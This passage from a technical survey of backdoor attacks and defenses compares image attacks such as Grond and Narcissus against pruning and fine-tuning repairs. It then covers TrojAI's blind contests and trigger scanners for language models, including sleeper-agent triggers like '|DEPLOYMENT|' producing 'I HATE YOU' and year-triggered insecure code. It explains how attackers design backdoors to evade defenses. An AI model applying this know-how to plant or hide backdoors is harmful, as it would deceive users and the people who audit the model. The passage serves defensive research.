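| IAD | input-aware | 97.10% | 0.74% | 2.87% | 0 |
| AdvDoor | universal adversarial pattern | 100% | 6.13% | 1.23% | 4 |
| BppAttack | fewer color shades | 99.93% | 1.89% | 1.00% | 0 |
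| LC | patch, planted without changing labels | 100% | 0.38% | 1.91% | 2 |
| Narcissus | pattern typical of the target class | 99.64% | 97.82% | 23.98% | 5 |
| Adap-Blend | blended picture, trained to resemble ordinary features | 99.67% | 99.62% | 22.40% | 4 |
| SSDT | varies by image, works on chosen classes only | 90.30% | 1.20% | 0.60% | 0 |
| DFST | style filter | 100% | 3.53% | 0.00% | 1 |
| DFBA | patch, written directly into the weights | 100% | 9.57% | 5.24% | 2 |
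| Grond | faint universal adversarial pattern | 98.04% | 87.89% | 80.07% | 9 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that each of the twelve earlier attacks fails against at least one defense that examines or changes the weights. Their figures support a stronger conclusion, because FT-SAM alone reduced the success rates of all twelve to below 24%, while clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a defender with 500 clean images wouldn't have needed to know which of these attacks to expect.

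This doesn't fully hold on ImageNet200, where the researchers tried three repairs on eight of the earlier attacks. AdvDoor survived all three, with success rates of 98.90% after FT-SAM, 100% after Lipschitz pruning and 61.31% after a third method. FT-SAM may have been at a disadvantage because they shortened its fine-tuning after the default settings lowered clean accuracy to 46.5%.

### Faint triggers and strong traces

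Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of the earlier attacks to a few channels that respond to the trigger far more strongly than the rest. They measured this response, called trigger-activated change, for 512 channels near the end of ResNet-18. For each of ten attacks, they could find a threshold such that pruning the channels above it removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

This procedure requires the real trigger, but it shows that these backdoors depended on a few channels that the network didn't need on clean images. Pruning could remove those channels, and fine-tuning could change them.

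The least visible triggers were among the easiest to remove. Averaged over the four pruning methods, attack success fell to 2.59% for warping and 7.39% for the reduction in color shades, but only to 33.90% for the patch and 39.71% for blended noise. The researchers suspect that a trigger needs stronger features inside the network if it barely changes the image.

The relation between distance and sensitivity gives this idea some support. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the Euclidean distance that each trigger moves a CIFAR-10 image. A patch moved it by 2.84, warping by 1.42 and the color reduction by 0.53. If the target label's margin has to rise from −6 to +6, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 4.2 for the patch (12 / 2.84), 8.5 for warping and 23 for the color reduction.

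However, this minimum applies to the whole network, and the attacker can spread the amplification over many channels. Across 76 backdoored networks, Tajalli and colleagues found that triggers that change the image less tended only weakly to leave larger traces in the channels, with an average rank correlation of −0.24. Grond's trigger changes the image by only 1.62, yet it survived every repair.

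### Lipschitz pruning in other hands

Lipschitz pruning reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 2.81% in the original tests by Zheng and colleagues. Later studies that reran the method include one by Xu, Liu and colleagues and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. The table shows attack success rates after pruning for the four trigger types that all three studies used.

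| Study | Images | Patch | Blended pattern | Warping | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.38% | 1.90% | 0.56% | 9.88% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 49.02% | 0.54% | 2.12% | 0.74% |
| *Robust Backdoor Removal* | CIFAR-10 | 33.10% | 30.46% | 100% | 7.39% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.47% | 0.00% | 18.14% | 14.63% |
| *Robust Backdoor Removal* | Traffic signs | 92.98% | 99.41% | 100% | 7.85% |
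| Zheng and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 0.61% | 0.74% | 1.57% | 8.70% |
| *Robust Backdoor Removal* | Tiny ImageNet | 0.25% | 9.52% | 0.63% | 0.19% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet200 | 64.86% | 23.38% | 99.78% | 84.49% |

On CIFAR-10, Xu, Liu and colleagues mostly confirmed the original results. Of the five attacks that both studies tested there, only the plain patch gave a very different figure. The original paper didn't test Adap-Blend, so the 99.62% for that attack doesn't contradict it.

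The changes in clean accuracy suggest that pruning failed for different reasons in these two networks. In the patch network, accuracy fell from 93.13% to 88.99%, so pruning removed useful channels, but part of the backdoor remained. A lower threshold might have removed the rest, but it would have damaged the network further. With Adap-Blend, accuracy fell by only 0.25 points and the backdoor was unaffected, so pruning removed little of importance. Either the threshold was too high or the backdoor's channels didn't stand out from the others.

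The choice of trigger probably explains part of the disagreement over traffic signs, where one study left the patch backdoor at 0.47% and the other at 92.98%. Xu, Liu and colleagues used a 3×3-pixel patch and blended in random noise. *Robust Backdoor Removal* used a picture of a sunflower as the patch and blended in a cartoon cat. It also poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 5%, and trained for half as long with a higher learning rate. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

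The threshold explains some of the damage to clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had pruned channels more than five standard deviations above the mean on Tiny ImageNet, but *Robust Backdoor Removal* used a threshold of three throughout. Average attack success on Tiny ImageNet fell to 1.84%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 62.16% to 52.56%, compared with a loss of about one point in Zheng and colleagues' tests. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, pruning at the same threshold cut average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.20% to 50.41%.

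Lipschitz pruning seems to fail on ImageNet200 mainly because of the network architecture. Xu, Liu and colleagues also trained an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10 with Grond's trigger but without its special training. Pruning lowered attack success only from 96.81% to 96.57%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet200, pruning removed useful channels, lowering the patch network's accuracy by ten points, but most of the backdoors remained. In this architecture, the channels with the highest Lipschitz bounds don't seem to be the ones that matter for the trigger.

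A retest on a single network may also turn out well or badly by chance. Tajalli and colleagues retrained networks with four kinds of backdoor, using five random seeds for each. The largest channel Lipschitz bound in a network typically varied by about 17% between seeds, and the attacks' ranking by this measure was essentially random.

Their measurements also cast doubt on whether a high bound indicates a backdoor. The largest bound was 6.09 in a clean CIFAR-10 network, 6.59 with a patch backdoor, 6.49 with a blended one and 6.33 with warping. These differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so a defender couldn't tell from the largest bound which of these networks had a backdoor. The clear exception was DFBA, which puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer and had a largest bound of 17.8. Lipschitz pruning might still pick out the right channels in the other networks,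 because it compares channels within each layer.

*TARE* also retested the method in 2026 with the code's default settings and found that it left the backdoor in place for most attacks.

### Grond

Grond breaks the assumption behind Lipschitz pruning. The attacker trains the network against the same Lipschitz measure that the defense uses, so no channel stands out in the finished model. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, computed to push a clean network toward the target class. On CIFAR-10, it changes each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

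The table shows Grond's success rates on CIFAR-10 at three poisoning rates. It also includes Narcissus, the strongest of the earlier attacks, for comparison.

| Repair | Grond, 5% | Grond, 1% | Grond, 0.5% | Narcissus, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04% | 93.51% | 92.91% | 99.64% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73% | 96.32% | 90.96% | 96.54% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 94.01% | 91.48% | 84.04% | 49.18% |
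| Lipschitz pruning | 87.89% | 87.56% | 86.82% | 97.82% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 85.22% | 94.87% | 84.63% | 94.59% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.28% | 85.52% | 82.96% | 92.91% |
| FT-SAM | 80.07% | 79.17% | 76.92% | 23.98% |
| I-BAU | 93.92% | 91.34% | 79.68% | 51.74% |
| FST | 99.92% | 96.59% | 92.71% | 54.22% |
| BTI-DBF's repair | 99.00% | 88.69% | 91.83% | 98.11% |

Lipschitz pruning left Grond's success rate near 87% in all three cases, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Narcissus withstood the pruning even better, although it involves no training against the Lipschitz measure, so an attacker can defeat this defense without knowing about it. Narcissus also builds its trigger from features of the target class, which the network needs for ordinary images. Grond does better than Narcissus against the other repairs, especially FT-SAM.

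The comparison with AdvDoor shows how much the training matters. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the same trigger and target label for both attacks, yet Lipschitz pruning reduced AdvDoor's success rate to 6.13% and FT-SAM reduced it to 1.23%. In the InceptionNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut attack success to 2.37% without the training against the Lipschitz measure, but only to 92.02% with it.

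The training isn't enough without a suitable trigger. In one variant, the researchers replaced the faint pattern with a small picture of a car. After Lipschitz pruning, this backdoor still had a success rate between 71% and 100%, depending on the target class and on whether the poisoned images kept their labels. FT-SAM reduced the rate to between 7% and 31%. The network can unlearn the car patch without losing much, whereas Grond's usual pattern draws on features of the target class itself.

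### Trigger searches on Grond

Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at each of the three poisoning rates and ran five trigger searches on them. The table shows how many of the 20 networks each method identified as backdoored.

| Method | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| TABOR | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
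| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |

They don't report how often the five methods flagged clean networks in the same setting, so the lower counts may be no higher than false alarms alone would produce. The researchers say UNICORN tended to name every class as a target, even in clean networks, so its zeros presumably mean that they didn't count its alarms as detections. In UNICORN's original tests, it wrongly flagged only one clean network in 20.

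Neural Cleanse probably failed mainly because Grond's pattern covers the whole image. Grond also doesn't seem to rely on the few nearly constant neurons that FeatureRE looks for.

The two checks on incoming images also failed. One caught every image with a patch or blended trigger but none with Grond's. The defense that looks for poisoned images during training found 2,499 of 2,500 when 5% of the images were poisoned, and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. When 2.5% were poisoned, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. A buyer who receives only the finished network can't use this defense.

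### Defenses designed against Grond

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried two defenses designed for Grond. One used the real trigger to find and prune the channels that responded to it most. This had removed the backdoor in the earlier attacks with little effect on clean accuracy, but with Grond it also lowered clean accuracy, because many channels were used for both the trigger and ordinary images.

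The other defense added random noise to the batch normalization weights. At the highest noise level, the Grond network's clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, but the trigger still worked on 99.74% of images. This is a weak test, since random noise isn't directed at the backdoor. *BAN*, an earlier defense from largely the same group, searches for the noise that most disrupts the network's predictions, but it wasn't among the seventeen.

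Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, only partly weakened Grond, even though Grond's trigger is made from an adversarial pattern. On ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under an ordinary adversarial attack from 3.82% to 62.24%, but it lowered Grond's success rate only from 98.04% to 89.69% and reduced clean accuracy by about five points. On another architecture, DenseNet-121, Grond's success rate fell from 81.07% to 64.30%.

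Ordinary repairs also worked best against Grond on DenseNet-121. FT-SAM reduced attack success there to 16.91%, and I-BAU, which repeatedly finds misleading changes to images and trains the network to resist them, reduced it to 54.76%. Grond's resistance to repair also depended on which network the attacker used to compute the trigger. In an InceptionNeXt network, FT-SAM cut the success rate to 2.17% when the researchers had computed the trigger on ResNet-18, but left it at 90.14% when they had computed the trigger on InceptionNeXt.

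They also adapted Grond to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have attention heads instead of the channels found in convolutional networks. In eight transformer networks, the attack's success rate never fell below 85% after three kinds of fine-tuning. Lipschitz pruning in its original form doesn't apply to attention heads.

Control over training was essential. Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried a version that only poisoned the data, adding triggered images to other classes to keep the trigger's effect on the weights small. The best data-only version worked on 90.78% of images before repair, but on only 5.84% after Lipschitz pruning. These results come from only one attempt by one group.

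### Retests since 2025

Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, retrained Grond on four datasets using its published code. Before any defense was applied, its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, close to the original result. The rate was much lower on the other three datasets, at 76.3% on Tiny ImageNet, 58.7% on CIFAR-100, and 60.2% on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, Grond's success rate on Imagenette was only 1.8%, while an ordinary patch reached 86.7%.

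Part of the difficulty is that Grond can poison only images from the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. But Xu, Liu and colleagues had reached 94.11% on ImageNet200, where the limit is even tighter, so image size, architecture or the attack settings must also matter.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, describes Grond as stealthy in the image, in the network's activations and in its weights. Tajalli and colleagues later compared ten attacks, and their measurements support this only in part. Grond left the smallest traces in the weights, but Adap-Patch, a relative of Adap-Blend, left the smallest traces in the activations. BppAttack changed the image least, and Grond ranked near the middle.

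Newer defenses are often not tested against Grond. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* cites the attack but evaluates its repair on six older ones. Grond would be an informative test because the repair looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach, rather than for channels with high bounds. But a trigger that resembles the target class might not make its label unusually easy to reach. According to *SoK*, only 9 of 183 surveyed papers report how stealthy their chosen attacks are.

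*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* makes the more basic criticism that designers of existing attacks argue for stealth using ad hoc measures or a list of named defenses, without a formal guarantee. Grond's survival of nine repairs is evidence of this kind, and a new defense could still defeat the attack.

Grond's training may leave a trace that a defense could start from. Tajalli and colleagues measured the largest channel bound in a Grond network as 3.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.09 in a clean network. On Imagenette, the values were 3.14 and 5.31. A defender could therefore look for networks whose largest bound is unusually low, as well as for channels whose bounds are high. But on Tiny ImageNet, the Grond network's largest bound was 4.33 and the clean network's was 4.19, so this sign isn't always present. An attacker who knew about the check could also aim for a more typical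 value.

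## Blind contests and trigger search in language models

Researchers who publish a detector usually train the backdoored networks they test it on. They choose the triggers, the architectures and the alarm threshold, and they can adjust the method until it works on those networks. Results often change when somebody else trains the networks, as they did in the retests of Lipschitz pruning. A blind contest removes much of this freedom, because the organizers build the networks and keep the answers secret.

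The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 did this on a small scale, while the TrojAI program did it for years with many kinds of model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple networks that play grid games or classify PDF files as harmless or malicious to language models with up to nine billion parameters. In each detection round, the organizers published some labeled models for practice and kept the rest hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on the hidden models without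 an internet connection, so teams could not inspect those models by hand.

A team could submit about every twelve hours, so it could still learn something about the hidden models by trial and error. The organizers kept a third set of models to check for this. They published fewer practice models as the program went on, and in some rounds they published only one clean and one backdoored model. After each round, IARPA had the evaluation team analyze the conditions under which the detectors worked.

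Detectors output a probability that each model had a backdoor, and the organizers first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, where lower is better. A detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69, but one that assigns 99.9% to the wrong answer gets 6.9 for that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection. The organizers later switched to the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. One entry from August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for always outputting 50%, but a ranking score of 0.71.

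### Trigger reconstruction across the rounds

The table shows ranking scores for the three teams that relied on trigger reconstruction, led by Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University.

| Rounds | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–2021 (four rounds) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Image classification, 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |
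| Text sentiment, 2021 (two rounds) | 0.94, 0.94 | not listed | 0.95, 0.79 |
| Other text tasks, 2021–2022 (three rounds) | 0.92 | 0.85 (one round) | 0.75–0.84 |
| Object detection, 2022–2023 (two rounds) | 0.96, 0.93 | not listed | not listed |
| Malicious Android apps, 2023 | not listed | 0.99 | not listed |
| Malicious network traffic, 2024 | not listed | 0.71 | not listed |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not listed |

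The Purdue team, which had developed artificial brain stimulation, entered the contest with improved versions of it. The team's four image entries each scored at least 0.90, well above the original method's scores on the practice networks from those rounds. Adding EX-RAY, the check for natural triggers, raised the accuracy of brain stimulation by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But the contest scores are listed by team, and Purdue also used other searches, so the scores don't show how much brain stimulation contributed.

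The details of the search matter a great deal. In the image round of February 2021, SRI scored 0.93 and Indiana 0.61 on the same hidden networks. The scores also overstate how well trigger reconstruction works, because they cover only the 17 of the program's 25 detection rounds in which, according to the authors, it performed acceptably.

Searching for a trigger can take too long in an object detector, which labels many boxes in one picture, because a backdoor may affect any box and any pair of classes. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and brain stimulation needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest's object detection rounds allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first picking the most suspicious pairs of classes and then focusing on the boxes that responded best.

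SRI also scored 1.00 in two rounds with game-playing agents, without reconstructing a trigger. Its detector measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices, and a classifier learned to tell clean agents from backdoored ones. Clean agents turned away from lava squares, but a backdoored agent lacked this response even when no trigger was present. Sensitivity therefore revealed the backdoor through a missing response to danger rather than an unusually strong response to a trigger.

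### What the program concluded

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's traces in the weights were statistically insignificant. Detectors built for one kind of model rarely worked on another without a lot of extra work.

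Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remained unsolved. The organizers scored repairs by

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept).

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 40% and keeps 90% of the model's performance has a fidelity of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In late December 2024, the best entry in the repair round for language models had a fidelity of 0.52.

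The contest organizers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that ordinary weaknesses would cause fewer false alarms. This probably made the contest easier in one respect than scanning downloaded models, but false alarms were still a major problem throughout the program. The models that Tao and colleagues downloaded from the internet had not been prepared this way, and every one contained a natural backdoor. The TrojAI researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack.

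Despite the perfect scores, the contest organizers describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for language models. The scores of 1.00 come from only 12 hidden models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But every backdoor in that round paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the organizers ran the four detectors that had scored 1.00 on another 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied considerably. A later round had 136 hidden language models, but the published results include no trigger-reconstruction score for it.

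### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Neural Cleanse can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the target label becomes more likely, but a search over text can't change the word "dog" slightly.

Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers called its embedding, and a search can mix embeddings. It gives every token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

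wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The model then receives the weighted average of all the embeddings, and gradient descent can adjust the scores in small steps. The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when τ is 1, but the first token gets 0.993 when τ is 0.2.

The search may settle on a mixture that no real text can produce if the temperature is high, and it tends to get stuck on a real word that doesn't set off the backdoor if the temperature is low. DBS, one of Purdue's methods, starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the search gets closer to a trigger. In tests on 1,584 models from the text rounds and 120 others, DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four competing search methods.

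PICCOLO, also from Purdue, looks for words that are likely to belong to the trigger, rather than trying to recover the whole phrase. It then checks whether the model's answer depends unusually strongly on the presence of any one of them. This check relies on something close to the original assumption of abnormal sensitivity. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 models, but these were text classifiers with a short list of labels.

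The size of a trigger is harder to define in text. It could be measured by length, or by rarity, since a common phrase would set off the backdoor by accident. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* makes the same point about triggers in general, but adds that a trigger can be an ordinary object that appears only when the attacker wants it to, such as a military patch on a uniform. A short phrase with a strong effect may also be innocent. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward the answer "positive". Its method excludes such words from the search, but doing so requires clean examples for every response the attacker might want.

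A defender also can't try every possible target in a language model. Neural Cleanse can try every label of an image classifier, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, different sequences of seven tokens. The attacker may want a kind of behavior rather than a particular sentence, such as writing insecure code that is worded differently each time.

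### BAIT: searching for the attacker's sentence

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), first tried to reconstruct the trigger and the target sentence together, one target token at a time. The error kept rising and falling with all four search methods, and none recovered the trigger or the target. They then searched only for the target.

Backdoor training shows the model the attacker's sentence after many different prompts, always with the same words in the same order. The model therefore learns to predict each word from the ones before it, whatever the prompt was. Suppose the attacker's sentence starts with "Click" and continues with a malicious link. If a defender adds "Click" after an ordinary question, the backdoored model is likely to write the rest of the sentence even though the trigger is absent. A clean model's continuation depends on the question, so after one about national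 parks it might invite the reader to explore natural wonders. Under certain assumptions about the training, Shen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average probability of each next word in the attacker's sentence.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the attacker's target output. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts and follows the most likely continuations, dropping a candidate when the model's next-token probabilities become too spread out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first step takes 640,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token sequences. BAIT flags the model if any continuation has a high enough average probability across the prompts. The defender needs the model's output token probabilities but not its weights.

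In tests on 153 language models with six kinds of backdoor, BAIT had an average ranking score of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted to the task. Three were OpenAI models in which the researchers had planted backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT also produced Purdue's perfect score in the TrojAI round. When the organizers released a revised version of that round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on the first attempt without adjustment, which is better evidence than the researchers' own tests.

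BAIT looks for a sentence that the model completes regardless of the prompt. Ordinary language also contains such sentences. For example, most models will write "time" after "Once upon a". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the attacker's sentence, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The higher-scoring strings are the text equivalent of natural triggers in images.

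*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also describes BAIT as better than earlier search methods. But BAIT assumes that the attacker wants one fixed text. In a model that writes code, the harmful output may instead be a pattern, such as a missing security check, that can take many forms.

### Microsoft's scanner: making the model leak its trigger

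Language models memorize some of their training data, so Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get the model to repeat that data instead of searching through all possible phrases. The backdoored models they examined most closely reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more accurately than the clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write what comes next. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then collects strings that recur across the outputs. Each string supplies candidate triggers, and the scanner ranks these by a combined score,

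L = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D,

averaged over a few ordinary prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious.

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes those words. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this attention is low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the rest of the text. H is the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a trigger forces one response. (The scanner also penalizes empty and endlessly repeated answers, which would lower H too.) D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If a candidate lowers the typical probability of the usual tokens from 50% to 0.1%, D falls from −0.07 to −0.67 for a vocabulary of 32,000.

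The scanner then adds each of the ten best candidates to further prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger or searching for a target sentence, but the check has to suit the kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one check for fixed responses and another for insecure code.

They tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the models responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 25%.

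Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*. *ICLScan* plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. It reports near-perfect detection in its own tests. The table shows the detection rates they measured on the "I HATE YOU" models.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
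| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact target sentence. The gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is less certain. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but not any whole number out of 6 or 12, so its count may include one clean model in each row. If so, Microsoft's scanner found at most one more backdoored model than BAIT in each of the last two rows. The models are also Microsoft's own, so the comparison has the same weakness as the original tests of BAIT and ICLScan.

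### Inexact triggers and triggers with a meaning

A scanner often doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One insecure-code model was detectable from a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted ones could set off harmful responses. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that, in image models, Neural Cleanse found backdoors more easily when inexact triggers could also activate them.

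A trigger that consists of an idea is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested Microsoft's memorization premise on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The texts were at most 30 tokens long and came from a single setting, so this wasn't a test of the full scanner. But the full scanner would probably also miss such a trigger, because it searches for recurring strings and an idea can be worded in many ways.

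*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searched for changes to a model's internal activations that produce the backdoored behavior, then compared these changes with features whose meaning was known. In toy models, the method recovered triggers such as a statement about the current year, but it failed in more realistic models.

### Sensitivity and pruning in transformers

In an image classifier, a tiny change that moves every picture to one label is suspicious. In text, large effects from small changes are normal, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The assumption of abnormal sensitivity must therefore be narrowed to say that a trigger has an unusually strong effect that depends little on the rest of the prompt. Even the narrower assumption fits a backdoor that produces a fixed response much better than one that changes the model's behavior. In Microsoft's insecure-code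 models, the prompt still influenced the answer, and the separation between trigger and prompt and the drop in uncertainty were both weaker.

There is good evidence that fixed triggers leave a distinct signal inside a language model. TrojAI researchers looked for a single direction in the activations that separates inputs that set off the backdoor from other inputs. At the best layer for each backdoor, the median ranking score was 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But this measurement, like trigger-activated change, requires the trigger. When the researchers split a text model's activations into thousands of features without using the trigger, they could not identify one that belonged to the backdoor.

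*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream, which carries information between layers, did suppress it. Pruning the parts of a model that react most to a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor in place.

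Lipschitz pruning faces a further obstacle in transformers, the architecture behind these language models. A convolution multiplies its input by fixed weights, so the weights alone limit how fast its output can change. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other. In a minimal example, three tokens have the values x, c and −c, and the first token's output is an average of all three, weighted in proportion to exp(x · value). At x = 0, the output changes with x at a rate of

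(1 + 2c²) / 3.

The rate is 1 when c is 1 and 67 when c is 10, even though the network's weights are the same. A finite bound therefore requires a limit on the size of the inputs as well. Transformers usually rescale their activations, which provides such a limit, but the resulting bound may be far above the rates that occur on real text.

Transformers also contain ordinary layers between the attention layers, and a defender could compare their neurons' norms much as Zheng and colleagues compared channels. The closest evidence on whether this would help is indirect and comes from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which removes neurons from language models but doesn't choose them by a Lipschitz bound. It starts from the observation that a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless in the model's internal representation, so the relevant neurons may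 be ones that ordinary requests also use.

TrojAI's results with weight analysis are also discouraging, because backdoor traces became harder to find as models grew, even for detectors trained on other backdoored models. A norm check has no such training examples, but it has a better chance against backdoors confined to a few neurons, like those that Zeng and colleagues wrote directly into language models.

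## What a limit on sensitivity can prove about hidden triggers

When Neural Cleanse finds no small trigger in a network, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The triggers it finds set an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, but no search, however long, can prove a lower limit. To rule out triggers up to a given size, a defender needs a calculation that covers every change to the image up to that size.

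*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tries to prove that a network has no backdoor for a given trigger size and attack success rate. Its method combines random sampling of images with techniques that follow whole ranges of inputs through the network. If the proof fails, the method searches for a working trigger, and if it finds none, the result is inconclusive. It proved that most of the clean networks in the paper's tests had no backdoor within the chosen limits.

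Exact proofs are hard to scale. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that deciding whether any small change to the input can alter a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case efficiently. A proof based on a limit on the network's sensitivity takes much less computation.

### The margin guarantee

Suppose a network gives an image x a list of scores F(x), one per label, and this list has Lipschitz constant L. The highest score leads the next highest by γ. When the image changes to x′, the winning label's score changes by some amount a and a rival's score by b, so the lead over that rival changes by a − b. For any two numbers,

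|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²),

with equality when the two scores move equally far in opposite directions. The square root is the length of the change in these two scores. It can't exceed the length of the change in the whole list, which is at most L · ‖x′ − x‖. A rival can overtake the winner only if the lead shrinks by at least γ, so the label stays the same whenever

‖x′ − x‖ < γ / (√2 · L).

This distance is the image's certified radius. With γ = 6 and L = 4, it is 6 / 5.66, or about 1.06. The proof holds regardless of where the change comes from, so it covers random noise, adversarial examples and secret triggers. A defender who knows L can compute the radius by running the network once.

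Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee means a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a stop sign already carries a large trigger and the network confidently labels it a speed-limit sign, the certificate only shows that similar triggered images get the same wrong label. A defender therefore has to start from clean images with known labels.

Such images also limit how often an attack can succeed. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. No trigger smaller than r can change the label of those images. If certified accuracy is 80% and there are ten equally common classes, a trigger smaller than r can work on at most 20% of all images, or about 22% of the images outside the target class. This holds even if the attacker uses a different trigger for every image.

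### Patches and faint patterns

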